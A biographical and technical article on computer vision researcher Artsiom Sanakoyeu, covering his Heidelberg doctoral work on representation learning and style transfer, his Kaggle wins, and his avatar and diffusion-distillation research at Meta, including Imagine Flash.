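# Artem Sanakoyeu: career in computer vision, generative AI at Meta, and Telegram writing

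## Education and doctorate at Heidelberg University

Artem Sanakoyeu is a computer vision researcher who signs his papers Artsiom Sanakoyeu. According to his homepage, he defended his doctorate at Heidelberg University in April 2021 and joined Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, in Zürich that June. By 2024 he was working in Meta GenAI, the company's generative AI organisation, where his projects included Imagine Flash, a method for generating images faster. He announced his promotion to Staff Research Scientist there in a post of the same name on Gradient Dude, his English-language Telegram channel. He also writes a Russian-language channel, эйай ньюз ("AI news" spelled in Cyrillic).

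### Basic concepts

Most of his doctoral work concerns representations. A representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from an image so that a computer can compare the image with others or process it further. Two photographs of the same car model should get similar lists, even if one shows the car from behind at dusk. Supervised training needs labels, which are answers that people have attached to the training images, such as the name of the car model. Self-supervised learning uses no labels and gets its training signal from the data itself, for instance by hiding part of an image and having the network predict the missing part.

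An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together to reproduce their input. The encoder turns an image into a representation, and the decoder turns that representation back into an image.

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. During training, developers add a known amount of noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise. Generating an image is slow because the network has to run many times in a row.

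### The degree and the dissertation

The Heidelberg Collaboratory for Image Processing's page *Artsiom Sanakoyeu* lists his degree as Dipl.-Inf., a diploma in computer science, but doesn't name the university that awarded it. The doctoral programme of HGS MathComp, Heidelberg's graduate school for mathematical and computational methods, funded him. His supervisor was Björn Ommer, who led the university's computer vision group.

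He defended his dissertation, *Visual Representation Learning with Limited Supervision*, on 13 April 2021. It starts from the problem that deep networks learn good representations only from very large sets of hand-labelled images, and that labelling images for every environment where a vision system might have to work is impractical. The representations must also carry over to objects, classes and tasks absent from training. Sanakoyeu aimed to learn representations that generalise in this way from few labelled examples.

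In his thesis, Sanakoyeu groups similar images and trains models on the groups, with or without labels. He also separates what a picture shows from the style in which an artist painted it, a task for which pixel-by-pixel labels cannot exist, and adapts human pose recognition to animals.

### Surrogate classes: CliqueCNN

*CliqueCNN* (2016) addressed learning without labels. Miguel Bautista and Sanakoyeu shared first authorship, and Ekaterina Sutter and Ommer were the other authors.

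Training a network to place video frames of athletes with the same posture close together is hard when there are thousands of frames and no one has marked which ones match. A crude similarity measure, computed from the directions of the edges in each frame, can reliably identify near duplicates and frames that look nothing alike, but it is mostly guesswork for pairs in between.

Bautista and colleagues used complete-linkage clustering to group frames into what they called cliques. This method measures a group by its least similar pair, so all members have to resemble one another. Grouping a frame with its nearest neighbours would not ensure this, because two frames can both resemble a third without resembling each other. Each clique serves as a surrogate class, labelled only by its number, and the network trains by sorting frames into cliques.

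Two cliques may show nearly the same posture, and training the network to separate them would teach it a false distinction. The method therefore solves an optimisation problem to fill each training batch with cliques that are very different from one another, while the batches together cover as many frames as possible. Pairs of doubtful similarity land in different batches, so the network is not trained to separate them. The main experiment used 20 cliques per batch. After a round of training, the network's new representation gives better similarities than the initial crude measure did, which makes larger cliques possible, and the procedure repeats. It settled in fewer than four rounds.

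*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* describes a family of such methods, which cluster representations, treat the clusters as classes and train a classifier on them.

The main test used Olympic Sports, a collection of competition videos in which annotators had marked similar and dissimilar postures. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen similar frame above a randomly chosen dissimilar one. Guessing gives 0.5. CliqueCNN reached 0.79. The next best method, which trains a separate classifier for each frame, reached 0.67, and the crude starting measure reached 0.58.

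"Without labels" probably needs a qualification here, because the network was a fine-tuned version of AlexNet, whose usual starting weights come from training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. AlexNet on its own already scored 0.65. In a separate object-classification experiment that used no ImageNet labels, the gain was smaller. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 48.1%, while a network trained with labels reached 68%. In the posture experiments, the network sometimes mistakenly matched a person facing the camera with a person facing away, since their outlines are similar.

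Sanakoyeu, Bautista and Ommer continued this research in two more papers, one at the CVPR conference in 2017 and one in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2018.

### Dividing the embedding space

Sanakoyeu and his colleagues extended the grouping idea to labeled data in *Divide and Conquer the Embedding Space for Metric Learning*, which they presented at CVPR in 2019. Sanakoyeu and Vadim Tschernezki were joint first authors.

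Metric learning trains a network so that similar images get nearby embeddings and dissimilar ones distant embeddings. A common training signal is the triplet loss. It takes an anchor image a, a positive image p of the same class and a negative image n of another class, and computes

loss = max(0, d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + α),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and α is a safety margin, 0.2 in this paper. If the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, the loss is 0.1 and the network has something to correct. If the negative lies at 0.9, the loss is zero and the triplet teaches nothing. In a large dataset most triplets are of that useless kind.

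The paper also addresses the problem that a single measure of distance has to cover every kind of similarity in the data, whether of shape, colour or identity, and often fits none of them well. Its method splits the images and the embedding jointly. For CARS196, a set of photographs of 196 car models, the method used an embedding of 128 numbers and four clusters.

1. The current network computes embeddings for all 8,054 training images. K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, sorts them into four clusters, which would hold about 2,000 images each if they were equal in size.
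2. Each cluster gets its own slice of the embedding, 128 / 4 = 32 numbers wide. Cluster 1 gets numbers 1 to 32, cluster 2 gets 33 to 64, cluster 3 gets 65 to 96 and cluster 4 gets 97 to 128.
3. Every training iteration picks one cluster at random and draws a batch of images from it. If the choice falls on cluster 2, the loss measures distance with numbers 33 to 64 only. The update changes the weights that produce those 32 numbers, and also the large shared network underneath, but not the weights belonging to the other slices.
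4. After every second pass through the data, the procedure puts the slices together, computes fresh embeddings with all 128 numbers and clusters the images again. An image can change cluster as the network improves.
5. Once training has converged, the four slices become one embedding of 128 numbers for good. A last round of training on the whole dataset adjusts this layer, so that distances agree across clusters.

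The split adds no parameters to the network. A full embedding is its four slices concatenated, so the squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of the squared distances between their corresponding slices.

Sanakoyeu and colleagues tested the network on 98 car models from CARS196 that were not in its training data. The score, Recall@1, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour shows the same model. With the margin loss, a more elaborate relative of the triplet loss, the method reached 84.6%, against 79.6% for the same loss without the division. They wrote that they beat the state of the art on all five of their datasets, but on CARS196 this is true only if one excludes DREML, which scored 86.0%. DREML, however, is an ensemble of 48 networks with 537 million parameters in total, compared with 25.5 million for the divided network.

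On Stanford Online Products, a larger set of product photographs, most of the improvement came from the choice of training images rather than from the slices. The baseline scored 72.7%. With eight clusters, drawing each batch from a single cluster but leaving the embedding whole raised the score to 75.0%, and adding the slices raised it to 75.9%. The network already places images from one cluster close together, so a negative drawn from the same cluster is harder to distinguish and the loss is less often zero. Replacing the clusters with random groups, while keeping the slices, gave only 73.2%.

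A follow-up, *Improving Deep Metric Learning by Divide and Conquer* (2021), presented the method as a wrapper for any existing metric learning approach and again reported tests on five benchmarks.

### The style-aware content loss

Style transfer redraws an image in an artist's style while keeping what it depicts. Sanakoyeu shared first authorship of *A Style-Aware Content Loss for Real-time HD Style Transfer* (2018) with Dmytro Kotovenko, and their co-authors were Sabine Lang and Ommer. The team gave an oral presentation of its method at the ECCV conference.

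The best-known earlier method, by Leon Gatys and colleagues, adjusts the output image step by step until its statistics match those of one painting. It took 200 seconds per image in the Heidelberg group's comparison. It also measures content with a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The group objected that one painting is not enough to represent a style, and that ImageNet was not compiled for artistic purposes. For each style, they started from one painting and used a program to collect related works from Wikiart, an online art collection, which gave them between 55 and 1,391 paintings.

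The system has three networks. The encoder E turns a photograph x into a representation E(x). The decoder G paints an image from that representation, so the stylised picture is G(E(x)). The discriminator D receives real paintings and stylised photographs and learns to tell them apart, while the encoder and decoder train to make its task harder. This pushes the output towards the style, but nothing in it guarantees that a photograph of a church still shows a church afterwards. That is the job of the content loss:

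content loss = average over photographs x of (1/d) · ‖E(x) − E(G(E(x)))‖²

Here d is the length of the representation. The encoder turns the photograph, and then the painting made from it, into lists of numbers, and the formula measures how far apart the two lists are.

The Heidelberg system makes the comparison in its encoder's own space because painters differ in which details they keep. Cubism disregards texture, for example, whereas Pointillism retains some of it. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would penalise every change to an object's shape, including changes that are part of the style. A fixed, pre-trained network would apply the same measure of content to Cézanne and Pollock. CycleGAN, another method at the time, translates the painting back into a photograph and compares the two photographs, but many different photographs could correspond to one abstract canvas. In the Heidelberg system,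 the encoder and decoder train together on one style, so the encoder learns to represent the details that style preserves. Images reconstructed from the Pollock encoder's representations had lost most of their objects, while those from the Gauguin encoder kept surfaces of a single colour but lost fine detail.

The formula alone has a trivial solution, because an encoder that gives every image the same numbers has a loss of zero. The full training objective therefore adds the discriminator's loss and a term that compares the photograph with the output after both have passed through a small learned filter. Without the filtered comparison, training collapsed after 5,000 iterations, and without the content loss it became unstable and often stalled.

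To evaluate their method, Sanakoyeu and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise 624 artists and measured how often it attributed a stylised photograph to the intended painter. Over 18 painters and 5,400 images per method, this "deception rate" was 0.393 for the new method, 0.147 for the second-placed method of Gatys and colleagues, and 0.139 for CycleGAN. Genuine paintings scored only 0.616, so the practical maximum is well below 1. The researchers also asked three art historians with doctorates to pick the best image from groups made by seven competing methods, with 1,000 groups per historian. The historians chose the new method in 49.5% of cases and the runner-up, that of Gatys and colleagues, in 17.8%.

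The art historians' judgments are stronger evidence than the deception rate, which may have been biased because a classifier of the same design, trained on the same art collection, also helped choose the training paintings. Most of the rival methods worked from a single painting, but CycleGAN had the full collections, so the extra paintings cannot account for the Heidelberg method's whole lead. However, CycleGAN's developers advise selecting the training photographs by hand, which the Heidelberg group did not do. The Computer Vision & Learning Group's page *Prof. Dr. Björn Ommer* lists a popular video on this work titled "Painter AI Fools Art Historians". The title overstates the result, because the historians in this comparison were choosing among machine-made images, not trying to spot the genuine one.

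The method was more clearly successful on speed. It processed a 768 × 768 pixel image in 0.07 seconds, about as fast as the quickest competing methods. Sanakoyeu and colleagues reported nine frames per second for high-definition video and called this "real-time", which is a loose use of the term.

Kotovenko and Sanakoyeu were first and second author, respectively, on two more style transfer papers in 2019. Since then, general-purpose embeddings from large pre-trained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 have replaced most networks trained for a single dataset, and diffusion models now restyle pictures from a written instruction.

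### Ommer's group and Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, one of the most widely used of those diffusion models, grew out of the same research group. The group moved with Ommer from Heidelberg to LMU Munich. Its code page, CompVis, hosts both the text-to-image model, released in August 2022, and the code for Sanakoyeu's style transfer paper.

Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer introduced latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (December 2021). Sanakoyeu, who had joined Meta half a year earlier, was not a co-author.

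Earlier diffusion models removed noise directly from pixels. Training the strongest of them took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and most of that computation went into detail that no viewer would notice. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder to compress images and then ran the diffusion on the compressed representation. An encoder that shrinks each side by a factor of eight turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid. The model removes noise from this grid over many steps, and the decoder turns the result into a full image in a single pass. A separate encoder processes the text, and its output guides the denoising network at each step.

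LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) stressed that the finished model runs on an ordinary graphics card. The start-up Stability AI supplied the servers used to train it.

Rombach and colleagues built the autoencoder for latent diffusion on VQGAN, another model from Ommer's group, rather than on Sanakoyeu's style transfer system. Both systems use a decoder to produce an image from an encoder's output, but the encoder in latent diffusion is meant to keep everything a viewer can see, while Sanakoyeu's had to discard whatever the painter would have left out.

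## Competitions, an internship and the move to Meta's Reality Labs

### Kaggle and the Carvana challenge

As a doctoral student, Sanakoyeu entered competitions on Kaggle, a website where companies and researchers post machine learning problems, often with prize money. The organiser publishes training data with the correct answers and test data without them. Teams upload predictions for the test data, and Kaggle scores them and ranks the teams. The final ranking uses test cases whose scores stay hidden until the end, so tuning an entry to the public leaderboard can lower its final rank.

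Sanakoyeu is a Kaggle Master, a title earned through strong results and one rank below Grandmaster, the highest. He says he has been among the top 50 competitors worldwide. In Sanyam Bhutani's *Interview with Kaggle Grandmaster, Senior CV Engineer at Lyft*, Vladimir Iglovikov said that only 150 of Kaggle's more than two million registered users were Grandmasters.

Sanakoyeu and Iglovikov were on the team that won the 2017 Carvana Image Masking Challenge against 734 other entrants. Carvana, which sells used cars online, photographs each car from 16 angles and wanted software to remove the studio background. According to *Multi-source adversarial transfer learning based on similar source domains with local features* (2023), Carvana's automatic process made errors on bright reflections and on cars similar in colour to the background, and a photo editor had to correct them. The training data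 consisted of 5,088 photographs of 318 cars, and each photograph had a hand-made mask showing which pixels belonged to the car.

Segmentation means deciding which object each pixel belongs to. Most of the team's networks were variants of U-Net, a network with an encoder, a decoder and extra connections between them. The encoder shrinks the image in stages, which helps it recognise large shapes but makes their positions less precise. The decoder enlarges the result, and at each size it also receives the encoder's output of the same size, which restores the position of the edges.

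In *TernausNet* (2018), Iglovikov and Alexey Shvets described one of the variants, which used VGG11, a network pre-trained on ImageNet, as its encoder. They credited Alexander Buslaev with the idea. They measured the benefit of the pre-trained encoder on aerial photographs of buildings instead of cars. The overlap between the predicted and true masks, calculated as their shared area divided by the total area they cover, rose from 0.593 with random starting weights to 0.686 with the pre-trained encoder.

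The winning entry was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of a LinkNet (another encoder-decoder design), a U-Net with a custom encoder and several U-Nets with VGG11 encoders. Averaging helps because different networks make partly different mistakes. Training the networks takes about 2,140 hours, or 90 days, on one Titan X Pascal graphics card, and computing the predictions takes another 320 hours. Iglovikov told Bhutani that the team had around 20 graphics cards, enough to finish training in less than a week if they shared the work evenly.

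Such expense makes sense mainly in a contest. While this one was still running, HackerNoon's *Hacking GTA V for Carvana Kaggle Challenge* reported that 396 teams had scores above 0.99 and predicted that the remaining competition would be over the third and fourth decimal places. The winners warned that their code was not ready for production. Iglovikov found Kaggle "close to useless" for learning to write production code, but his competition results helped him get an interview at Lyft, where he worked on self-driving cars.

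Sanakoyeu's GitHub profile, asanakoy, also lists fourth place in a contest to count Steller sea lions. In 2019 his team came 10th of 2,131 in Humpback Whale Identification, a contest to recognise individual whales. The task was close to his doctoral research, and that July he gave a talk in Heidelberg on identifying the whales with metric learning.

The same year, he was second author of *Semi-Supervised Segmentation of Salt Bodies in Seismic Images* (2019), with Yauhen Babakhin and Hirotoshi Kitamura. The paper is about finding underground salt deposits, whose locations help oil and gas companies decide where to drill. The three used self-training, in which a model labels new images and then learns from its own labels. Mistakes in those labels can grow with each round, so they used an ensemble to limit the effect. Sanakoyeu soon used self-training again, with a different safeguard.

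### The Facebook internship: dense pose for chimpanzees

In September 2019 Sanakoyeu began an internship with Andrea Vedaldi and Natalia Neverova at Facebook AI Research, part of the company later renamed Meta. His homepage now describes the internship only as "at AI Research", but a footnote in the resulting paper names the employer. He was first author of that paper, *Transferring Dense Pose to Proximal Animal Classes* (2020), and presented it at CVPR with his co-authors Vasil Khalidov, Maureen McCarthy, Vedaldi and Neverova.

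Dense pose recognition matches every visible pixel of a body to a point on the surface of a standard 3D model, whereas ordinary pose recognition finds only a few points, such as the elbows and knees. For each pixel, a network predicts a body-part number and two coordinates, u and v, that locate the point on that part. The existing dataset for people had required more than five million hand-marked points, and repeating that for thousands of animal species would be impractical. Sanakoyeu and colleagues therefore tried to teach a network to predict the dense pose of chimpanzees without training it on any labelled chimpanzee images.

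They first needed to match points on a chimpanzee to points on a person. They divided a 3D model of each into 32 matching parts. Then they described every surface point by its average distance along the surface to each part, and paired the points with the most similar descriptions.

Next they trained a "teacher" network on labelled photographs of people and animals. It learned body coordinates only from people, since no other species had such labels, but it could learn to find and outline bodies from other animals too. A network trained only on people scored 9.4 out of 100 at outlining chimpanzees, compared with 40.7 for one trained only on bears and 57.3 for one trained on people and animals together. The researchers had suspected that fur, clothing and surroundings might matter more than biological kinship. Treating all species as a single class also raised the score, which was only 50.5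 when the network had to tell them apart.

The teacher then generated labels, known as pseudo-labels, for unlabelled chimpanzee footage from a collection of 18,556 clips recorded by motion-triggered cameras in Africa. A "student" network started as a copy of the teacher and trained further on the original data and the pseudo-labelled footage.

Since many pseudo-labels were wrong, the teacher also had to estimate its own reliability. For each coordinate it predicted both a value ŷ and an expected error σ. Leaving out a constant, the training loss was

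loss = ½ · (log σ² + (ŷ − y)² / σ²),

where y is the correct value. If the actual error is 0.1, the loss is −1.8 when σ is also 0.1. It rises to −0.7 for an overcautious σ of 0.5 and to 8.6 for an overconfident σ of 0.02, so the network does best by guessing its error correctly. A similar adjustment calibrated its confidence about body parts. Sanakoyeu and colleagues discarded animals that the teacher had detected with low confidence. On each remaining animal they kept only a few body points, and the best result came from the five points whose body part the teacher was surest of.

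The pose test set contained 662 photographs with 933 hand-labelled chimpanzees. Average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed and false detections, rose from 33.4 for the teacher to 34.9 for the student. Keeping up to 10,000 points per animal instead of five lowered the student's score to 27.6, so limiting the number of points was essential. Choosing the most reliable points mattered less, since five random points gave 34.5 and repeated training runs with the best method varied by about half a point.

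The student improved more at finding chimpanzees in the camera-trap footage, where its score rose from 50.5 to 59.2. Almost all of that gain came from the pseudo-labelled boxes and outlines, since a student trained without pseudo-labelled body points reached 59.0.

The researchers trained on no labelled chimpanzees, but they used the labelled test photographs to choose which animals to train on and reported the number of body points that worked best on those photographs. The scores may therefore slightly overstate how well the method would work on a species with no labels at all. Neverova and Sanakoyeu continued the research in *Discovering Relationships between Object Categories via Universal Canonical Maps*, a 2021 CVPR paper on which they were joint first authors.

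### Predicting traffic

Sanakoyeu returned to competition in 2020, when Lyft's self-driving division ran a Kaggle contest on predicting where the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a self-driving car will go. Sanakoyeu, Dmytro Poplavskiy and Artsem Zhyvalkouski came third of 935 teams. They trained several models to predict the movements and another to combine the predictions. Iglovikov was by then on the organisers' side. *How to Build a Motion Prediction Model for Autonomous Vehicles* (Luca Bergamini, Iglovikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced Lyft's data and software to newcomers.

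Part of that code went into an entry for the 2021 motion prediction challenge run by Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. Stepan Konev, Kirill Brodt and Sanakoyeu (2022), in *MotionCNN*, drew each traffic scene from above as an image with 25 layers. Three showed the map, 11 showed the positions of the vehicle or person in question over the past second, and 11 showed everyone else's. An image-recognition network turned this picture into six possible paths for the next eight seconds, with a confidence for each:

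loss = −log Σₖ cₖ · exp(−½ Dₖ)

Here cₖ is the confidence in path k, and Dₖ is the sum of the squared distances between that path and the real one. The loss is low if at least one of the six paths is close to the real one and the network assigns it reasonable confidence. The loss is high if the network puts all its confidence in a left turn and the car turns right.

The entry came third on the official measure, which takes the confidences into account, scoring 0.214 to the winner's 0.328. It came first when only the closest of the six paths counted, with an average error of 0.74 metres to the winner's 1.04. The network was apparently good at including the right path but less good at identifying it. Training took three days on one graphics card. Sanakoyeu was third author, listed under Heidelberg with a note that he was now at Reality Labs.

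### Reality Labs and *Avatars Grow Legs*

After joining Reality Labs in June 2021, Sanakoyeu co-authored *VisCo Grids*, a paper on a method for reconstructing 3D surfaces that stores the shape in a grid instead of a neural network. He announced on Gradient Dude that he would present it at the NeurIPS conference.

His next paper from this period dealt more directly with virtual reality. A headset and two hand controllers track the user's head and hands, but a convincing avatar also needs legs. The headset's downward-facing cameras rarely capture the user's legs clearly, and the same head and hand positions fit many leg positions, such as standing with feet together or apart.

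*Avatars Grow Legs* (Yuming Du, Robin Kips and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to fill in the missing movement. Du, the first author, was an intern at Meta. Sanakoyeu, the last author, described the paper as work he and his intern did before their team moved to generative AI. They presented it at CVPR that year.

For each frame, the model receives 54 numbers that describe the position and orientation of the head and both hands, and how fast each is changing. It outputs the rotations of 22 joints, which software can use to pose a body and place it under the known position of the head. The model processes 196 frames at a time. Denoising takes five steps, and at each one the network uses the head and hand data to estimate the clean movement instead of predicting the noise.

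The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple design whose layers here alternate between mixing information across frames and mixing the numbers within each frame. For diffusion, the network needs the amount of remaining noise as an input, but the mixing weakens that information as it passes through the layers. Du and colleagues therefore added it again at every block of layers. This cut jitter, which measures how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes, by nearly half or more compared with supplying the information once at the start.

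They tested the model on AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings. They compared it mainly with AvatarPoser, the strongest earlier method for the same three tracked points, and with their own MLP without diffusion.

| Method | Mean joint error (cm) | Lower-body error (cm) | Velocity error (cm/s) | Jitter (100 m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AvatarPoser | 4.18 | 7.59 | 27.70 | 14.49 |
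| MLP without diffusion | 3.93 | 6.88 | 22.85 | 13.01 |
| *Avatars Grow Legs* | 3.71 | 6.84 | 18.59 | 7.26 |
| Recorded motion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

The plain MLP had already achieved nearly all of the improvement in leg position, and diffusion added little. The average lower-body error was still almost 7 cm, more than four times the upper-body error of 1.55 cm. Diffusion did make the motion smoother, which matters in virtual reality because a trembling leg is easy to notice. The model also handled lost tracking better, which happens when a hand leaves the cameras' view. With 10% of the input frames missing, its mean error was 6.38 cm, against 10.34 cm for AvatarPoser.

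The model generated 196 frames in 35 milliseconds on an Nvidia V100, and Sanakoyeu gave the speed as 30 frames per second. Du and colleagues called this real-time, but a V100 is a data-centre card, far more powerful than the chip in a headset. The model estimates all 196 frames together, so its estimates for early frames can use later head and hand movements that a live system would not yet have. Accuracy in live use may therefore be lower than in the table.

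The avatar's feet also sometimes sank through the floor, because the model doesn't represent the floor as solid. Du and colleagues proposed adding physical constraints. *Real-Time Simulated Avatar from Head-Mounted Sensors* (2024), which cites their paper, instead uses the headset's sensors to control a physically simulated body.

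## Image generation at Meta and later career

### The move to GenAI and the promotion

Sanakoyeu's team moved to generative AI after its work on *Avatars Grow Legs*, and in 2023 he finished a generative AI project that earned him a promotion. His homepage lists no news after June 2021, so it doesn't help date the move.

He announced on Gradient Dude that he had risen from Senior to Staff Research Scientist (E6 at Meta) thanks to a project he "proposed, led, and completed last year". He called Senior a "terminal level", where many people stay for good, and expected further promotions to be much harder than the climb from junior (E3) to senior (E5). The project was not yet public, and he did not name or describe it, so the post does not link it to a particular paper.

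The announcement is undated, but the posts after it discuss SD3-Turbo, an image generator, and Suno v3, a music generator, as new. Both became public in March 2024, so the promotion probably came that month or shortly before, which would make "last year" 2023.

His papers from late 2023 onwards are about making diffusion models run faster. The time needed to generate an image is roughly the number of denoising steps multiplied by the time each step takes. *Cache Me if You Can* (2023), with Felix Wimbauer as first author and Sanakoyeu as seventh, shortens each step by storing and reusing intermediate results from inside the network. *Imagine Flash* reduces the number of steps.

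### Imagine Flash

In *Imagine Flash*, Kohler, Pumarola and colleagues (2024) set out to speed up Emu, which Meta (2024) described as its first foundational model for image generation. Sanakoyeu contributed equally with Jonas Kohler, Albert Pumarola and Edgar Schönfeld, and all seven authors listed Meta GenAI as their affiliation. Meta's page for the paper is dated 18 April 2024.

The version of Emu they used has 2.7 billion parameters and produces images of 768 × 768 pixels. It needs at least 50 network calls for a good image. In most of the experiments it ran for 25 steps, with two calls per step because of classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with the text prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Imagine Flash is trained to produce the guided result directly, so it needs one call per step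 and three in all, about a seventeenth as many as Emu. The total time falls by less, since the text encoder and the image decoder still have to run.

Stopping Emu after three steps gives poor images, so the team used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output with less computation. Emu was the teacher, and the student started as a copy of it.

#### What the student sees in training

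In ordinary distillation, developers take a real image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε

The timestep t runs from 0, a clean image, to about 1,000, almost pure noise. The weights αₜ and σₜ set the proportions of image and noise in xₜ. The teacher removes the noise from xₜ in several small steps, and the student learns to reach the same result in one.

Because xₜ still contains traces of a real photograph, the student learns to rely on them. Those traces are missing when someone later uses the student to generate an image, since it starts from pure noise and any picture in its next input comes from its own previous prediction. A student that has learned to preserve the picture in its input will also preserve its own mistakes. If its first prediction gives a dog a fifth leg, the later steps will tend to keep the leg and sharpen it.

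Other researchers had already noticed that even the noisiest training images often contained a little of the original image, and had proposed starting from pure noise in training as well. Kohler and colleagues objected that this fixes only the first step, because the training input at every later step still contains the original image.

Their remedy, backward distillation, makes the student practise on its own intermediate results. The three-step student works at timesteps 999, 750 and 500. To train it for the last of these, the procedure would go as follows:

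1. Start from pure noise and run the student for two steps, from 999 to 750 and from 750 to 500. This gives the half-finished image that the student would have at that point in actual use.
2. Give the half-finished image to both networks. The teacher removes the noise over several steps, with guidance, and the student does so in one.
3. Measure the squared difference between the two clean images and adjust the student to reduce it.

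Running the student first adds little computation to training, because it takes at most two extra calls and does not require computing gradients through them.

#### The shifted reconstruction loss

Early denoising steps settle the composition of an image, and late ones add detail. The shifted reconstruction loss changes the teacher's starting point so that the student learns composition in the early steps and detail in the late ones. The teacher starts from the clean image that the student has just predicted, with fresh noise added, rather than from the student's half-finished image. It then denoises this input in eight steps.

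The amount of fresh noise depends on the stage. When the student is at timestep 999, the teacher starts from 990, where so little of the student's picture remains that the teacher can redraw most of it to suit the prompt. In one example, the student's first step had drawn something like a small panda, and the teacher turned it back into a dog. At 750 the teacher starts from 950, noisier than the student's own input, and can still make large changes. At 500 it starts from 200, so it keeps the student's composition and can do little more than sharpen the details.

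#### Noise correction

The last of the new components applies only when the student is generating an image, and it needs no training. After each step, the sampler builds the next, less noisy input from two parts:

next input = α · (estimated clean image) + σ · (predicted noise)

Emu predicts noise and computes the clean image from that prediction. At the first step the input is pure noise, so a correct prediction would copy the input and leave a black image. Training penalises black images, which pushes the network towards a wrong noise prediction. This helps in estimating the clean image, but the same wrong prediction also enters the second part of the sum and causes errors in the following steps.

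Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the actual starting noise, which the sampler already knows. The images came out with stronger colours.

They also trained the student model against a discriminator, a method Sanakoyeu had used for style transfer in Heidelberg. Training took 15,000 iterations on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

### How close the student came to Emu

The main automatic scores were FID and the CLIP score, both computed on 5,000 examples from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The CLIP score estimates how well an image fits its prompt, so higher is better. CompBench tests whether images match specific details of the prompt, such as which object is red or which objects are next to each other. The last column below averages its six categories.

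| Method | Steps | FID | CLIP score | CompBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu | 25 | 35.7 | 30.8 | 53.2 |
| Emu, stopped early | 3 | 66.5 | 25.6 | – |
| Step distillation | 4 | 45.8 | 30.2 | 42.3 |
| ADD | 4 | 39.1 | 29.6 | 42.7 |
| LCM | 3 | 59.1 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| Imagine Flash | 1 | 40.4 | 29.0 | 46.6 |
| Imagine Flash | 2 | 34.7 | 30.1 | 48.6 |
| Imagine Flash | 3 | 35.5 | 30.2 | 48.3 |

The team applied the earlier methods step distillation, ADD and LCM to the same Emu model. Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz, who had developed latent diffusion in Ommer's group, wrote the ADD paper with one other researcher. ADD's training code was not public, so the Meta team wrote its own version from the published description. ADD might have performed somewhat better in its developers' own implementation.

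Kohler and colleagues wrote that the three-step student matched Emu's performance. It did on FID, but it lost about five points on CompBench, and its score for colours fell from 51.8% to 42.7%. The two-step student was slightly better than the three-step one on FID and CompBench and practically equal on the CLIP score. By these measures, the third step seems to add very little, and most of the benefit comes from going from one step to two.

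The team tested the components by removing them one at a time from the three-step student. Without backward distillation, FID rose from 35.5 to 44.2. Without the shifted reconstruction loss, it rose to 45.9, and the CLIP score dropped to 25.7, about what Emu scores when stopped after three steps. Removing the discriminator raised FID less, to 39.0. Noise correction made no difference to FID, and the evidence for it is example images in which the colours look better.

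The team also had people compare Imagine Flash with two public few-step models, ADD-LDMXL and Lightning-LDMXL. LDMXL is the paper's name for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion. Each model produced images for 1,000 prompts in three steps. For each pair, five of 42 trained annotators voted on which image was more visually appealing, and the majority decided. Imagine Flash won 71.2% of the comparisons with the ADD model and lost 27.6%. Against the Lightning model it won 60.6% and lost 18.4%, and the rest were ties.

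These margins are clear, but they don't isolate the effect of the distillation method, because the rival models started from Stable Diffusion XL and Imagine Flash started from Emu. Some of the preference may be for Emu's images, and Kohler and colleagues advised caution for the same reason. The ADD and Lightning models did better on FID, scoring 31.8 and 32.5 at three steps against Imagine Flash's 35.5. Kohler and colleagues instead emphasised the change from each base model. The two rivals' FID was 30% and 33% worse than that of Stable Diffusion XL, while Imagine Flash's was marginally better than Emu's.

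The annotators did not compare Imagine Flash with Emu itself, and they judged only visual appeal, not whether the images matched the prompt. The CompBench results are a better guide to prompt matching, and Emu did better on that benchmark.

### Later work on cheaper diffusion

Sanakoyeu published two more papers with a Meta GenAI affiliation in 2025. Both are about diffusion transformers, which divide a compressed image into square patches and process each patch as a unit called a token.

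*FlexiDiT* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), which lists Sanakoyeu as sixth of ten authors, varies the size of the patches. Doubling the side of each patch leaves a quarter as many tokens, so a step takes less than a quarter of the computation but loses fine detail. Early steps involve little fine detail, so the method uses large patches at first and small ones later. Converting an existing model takes less than 5% of the computation used in its original training. The paper reports using over 40% less computation for images without a drop in quality, and up to 75% less for video. Anagnostidis and colleagues presented the method as a poster at CVPR.

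Like Imagine Flash, *Autoregressive Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (Kim, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem that a few-step student model compounds its own errors. Yeongmin Kim, a researcher at the South Korean university KAIST, did the work as an intern at Meta GenAI. Sanakoyeu was the last author, and Du was also on the team.

Imagine Flash had trained the student on its own flawed intermediate images. Kim and colleagues kept the teacher's correct ones for training but let the student use all the earlier steps instead of only the most recent one. For example, a student might generate an image in four steps, from the starting noise x₄ to the finished image x₀. It would compute x₁ from x₂ alone in ordinary step distillation, but from x₄, x₃ and x₂ in autoregressive distillation.

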